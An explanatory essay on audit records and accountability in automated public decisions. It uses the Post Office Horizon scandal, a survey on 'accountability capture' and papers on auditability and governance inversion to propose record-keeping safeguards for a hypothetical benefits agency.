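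A sealed audit store protects an entry against later changes, but it also preserves any false attribution the entry had when it arrived. To find out who made a change, an investigator would need a separate log of what support staff did with their special access. Fraser found that Fujitsu had lacked adequate records of this access for years and seemed to have corrected the problem only in about 2017. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how often staff used the access.

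### How courts treated Horizon's figures

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament removed that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The presumption saves time when the computer runs a till or a set of traffic lights, but it meant that a subpostmaster had to find a fault in a national computer system from inside one branch, while Fujitsu held the error reports.

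Subpostmasters fared little better in civil cases. The Post Office told the later public inquiry that, until the 2019 judgment, it had understood them to be contractually liable for every loss in their branches. It also treated the accounts they submitted as settled, even when they disputed the figures. A barrister's *Advice on the Common Issues Trial Judgment* notes that Fraser's earlier ruling, in March 2019, ended this.

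Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, fought such a case without a lawyer in 2007. The High Court found no evidence of a fault in Horizon and ordered him to pay about £26,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 in costs. Another subpostmaster, Mrs Stubbs, had run her branch satisfactorily for many years when unexplained shortfalls appeared. In an extract published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), Fraser describes her "numerous and concerted attempts" to find out how they could have arisen.

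Fujitsu's records contained the evidence subpostmasters needed. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one fault had "been around for years" and affected a number of branches most weeks. Fraser found that Fujitsu often closed fault reports with a misleading code that blamed the user, sometimes after a visiting engineer or auditor had witnessed the problem. He concluded that there was a material risk that Horizon had caused the shortfalls in branches between 2000 and 2017.

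Litigation brought these documents out, but it was very expensive and some of them came too late. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 more entries from its log of known errors in September 2019, two months after the trial ended. The Post Office settled the claim that December for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs.

### From disclosure to sanctions

Correction and punishment have moved at very different speeds. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the Horizon schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people by the end of September 2026. It also announced an independent review for subpostmasters who had been refused a fixed payment for lack of evidence. If records no longer exist after 20 years, people can be refused compensation for losses they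 suffered.

Parliament has questioned the organisations involved, but its powers are limited. A select committee urged Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment towards compensation, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The committee could embarrass Fujitsu but could not order it to pay. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) page links to a public dashboard where outsiders can at least check what has happened to the inquiry's recommendations.

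The public inquiry could demand documents and question witnesses, but its chair had no adequate means of compelling Jane MacLeod, who lives in Australia, to testify. MacLeod, the Post Office's top lawyer from 2015 to 2019, declined to give oral evidence. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal. The allegation is that she failed to cooperate with the inquiry. It does not cover the main events of the scandal, which the regulator and the police are still investigating.

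### Who keeps the record

The Post Office had a conflict of interest because it demanded the money, in many cases brought the prosecution, and decided whether to request the audit data. A benefits agency that investigates claimants and stores their records has the same conflict. Two changes would reduce this conflict.

When a claimant disputes a decision, the agency's software should automatically send the authority record to her and the appeal body at the same time, free of charge. The agency could remove details that would endanger someone or expose an active fraud investigation, but it should tell the appeal body what it removed.

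The second is a copy outside the agency's control. A simple version uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. The agency could send the day's hashes to an independent archive every evening. If it later edited a record, the record's hash would no longer match the archived one. A hash can't restore a deleted record, so the archive also needs an encrypted copy of the record. To protect claimants' privacy, the appeal body could hold the key and use it only in a dispute.

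Neither measure would catch a false entry when someone created it. Support staff should therefore have their own identities in the system, so that a technician's correction never appears as an officer's or a claimant's action. The log of their work should go straight to the outside archive, because people with enough access to change an account may also be able to change the log.

### Accountability capture

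More recording can change the work that it is supposed to document. Philip Agre observed in 1993 that organisations rearrange human activities so that computers can track them. An organisation breaks the work into units, decides how they fit together, makes people work that way, installs the tracking and then analyses the results. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) builds on Agre's work to argue that records for accountability can have the same effect. In one example, an office counts how often employees tap their cards at the door. Some employees start tapping in and leaving again, so the employer sets a minimum length for a visit and has to track departures too.

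At the benefits agency, the software might count a review as genuine if the officer has opened at least one document. Officers would soon learn to open one whether or not they had time to read it, and the record would look better even though the reviews had not improved.

To see what happens in practice, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They then screened this group for experience of working with or managing algorithmic systems until they had 100 respondents, from 21 countries. Most had five years' experience or less. Respondents answered multiple-choice questions and could add comments.

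| Finding | Respondents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about its system automatically | 87 |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74 |
| Record-keeping has changed the organisation | 58 (50 of whom called the changes positive) |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47 |
| It keeps records for legal or regulatory compliance | 31 |
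| Employees have tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23 |
| Employees have changed their behaviour | 22 |
| It must record things that it would prefer not to | 16 |

Some of the changes helped, such as handling customers' details more carefully. Others defeated the purpose. One respondent described people altering information in bulk to meet their targets, then changing it back after the audit. Another mentioned an "Orwellian feeling" among staff.

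The survey shows that these problems occur, but not how common they are, because respondents weren't a random sample and reported on their own organisations. The survey also covers all kinds of record-keeping about these systems, much of it for ordinary management, so it can't isolate the effect of records kept for a court or regulator. Still, more respondents reported that records were used for staff monitoring than for legal compliance, which is a warning.

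The benefits agency can respond by restricting what managers do with the records. Appeal bodies need to see that officer 417 spent 11 seconds on the claim. The team manager mostly needs team-wide figures, which are enough to show that the workload is too high. The agency should bar managers from using individual times to set bonuses or rank officers, and should log each time someone opens an officer's record. It could make an exception for investigations into suspected misconduct and tell the officer what the investigator examined. These limits would make it harder to spot an officer who never reads anything, but planted errors and blind reviews would give the agency better evidence of that than recorded times.

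Agencies should also limit how long they keep records. The GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, although one respondent thought that it and other rules require "endless retention" of business records. A sensible period for an authority record would last until the claimant can no longer appeal and the agency can no longer demand money back. If the agency can reclaim payments for five years, it should keep the record for at least that long. A dispute or prosecution should pause this period, since Horizon's victims were still contesting convictions many years later. The record should leave out details with no bearing on the decision, such as the officer's mouse movements.

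### Auditability and accountability

A decision can have a complete and well-protected record and still have nobody to answer for it. *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* (Heilbrunn, 2026), a discussion paper from ESCP Business School that has not been peer reviewed, separates accountability from auditability. A decision is auditable if others can reconstruct it and check that people followed the procedure. Accountability requires someone who can justify the decision and answer for its consequences.

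In Heilbrunn's example, recruitment software leads a company to reject an applicant. The data scientist, the personnel specialists and the manager can each account for part of the decision, but none can account for all of it. This resembles the problem of many hands, but he adds that as organisations get better at tracing decisions, it becomes harder to find anyone who can take responsibility for them.

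He has shown that the two don't always occur together, but not that one causes the other. His examples are hypothetical, and long chains of contributors would exist even if nobody kept a log. His standard is also stricter than Bovens's, under which a forum can hold the organisation to account even when no individual can explain everything. Horizon suggests a more ordinary failure. Its audit store made many disputes traceable, but the people with the power to consult it often didn't.

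Heilbrunn's warning is most useful when a record consists mainly of reviewers' clicks. An auditor could confirm that an officer had approved every suspension without asking who set the threshold at 0.80. The agency should therefore record managers' decisions as carefully as officers'. The entry for the threshold would name the head of fraud control and list the alternatives, any objections, and the number of wrongful suspensions each option would probably cause. If a threshold of 0.80 would cause 120 wrongful suspensions a month and 0.90 would cause 40, the person who chose 0.80 should have to explain why.

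Managers can avoid records as easily as officers can. In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a critic's claims about Horizon. A senior colleague arranged an urgent review, then told the same people later that day to stand down. The emails survive, but the version in court was too heavily redacted to show why he changed his mind. An agency can prevent some of this by configuring its software to reject a new threshold or workload target until a named manager has entered a reason. The agency can't ensure the reason is honest, so an appeal body or regulator must also be able to summon the manager.

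### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

Signatures, committees and audits could also make a system harder to control. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), a preprint from August 2026, proposes that growing regulation of complex AI can make an organisation look better governed while it loses practical control. This could happen through four mechanisms:

- Fragmentation of authority: legal, compliance, ethics, audit and technology teams each get part of the job, and nobody has enough authority to decide.
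- Symbolic governance: the organisation sets up visible bodies, such as an ethics committee, that can't stop anything.
- Externalisation of control: the organisation remains answerable, but vendors and cloud companies control the systems and the information about them.
- Authority paralysis: people who oversee the system delay acting because they fear liability or aren't sure that the decision is theirs.

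The hypothesis is that adding governance can itself weaken control, which goes further than the familiar complaint that official policies don't affect daily work. The preprint derives six propositions from earlier theory, presents them as exploratory and doesn't test them. It predicts that the effect will be strongest where systems are complex, dependence on vendors is high and internal authority is already weak.

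A test would have to separate the effect of regulation from the reasons for it. Banks and hospitals use complicated systems from outside suppliers and face heavy regulation, so comparing them with less regulated businesses could lead researchers to blame the rules for problems that the technology caused. Horizon is a good example of externalised control, because the Post Office depended on Fujitsu for both the system and accurate information about it. But that dependence began in 2000, long before anyone regulated AI, so it doesn't support the claim that regulation was the cause.

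The preprint, which doesn't oppose regulation, recommends giving someone a real veto, setting clear routes for raising problems, and securing contractual rights to inspect vendors' systems. For the benefits agency, a real veto means naming one official who can halt all automatic suspensions without waiting for a committee. The vendor's contract should also guarantee access to logs and error reports during a dispute, at a price that doesn't deter requests.

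The agency can also send the record of a halt to an independent archive, an appeal body and a regulator without requiring their approval, so they wouldn't slow the official down. To find out whether its safeguards have made it slower, the agency could run a drill before and after adding each new layer of governance. It would plant a fault in a test copy of the fraud system and measure how long staff took to report it and how long the official took to stop the suspensions. Results from many agencies would begin to test the hypothesis.
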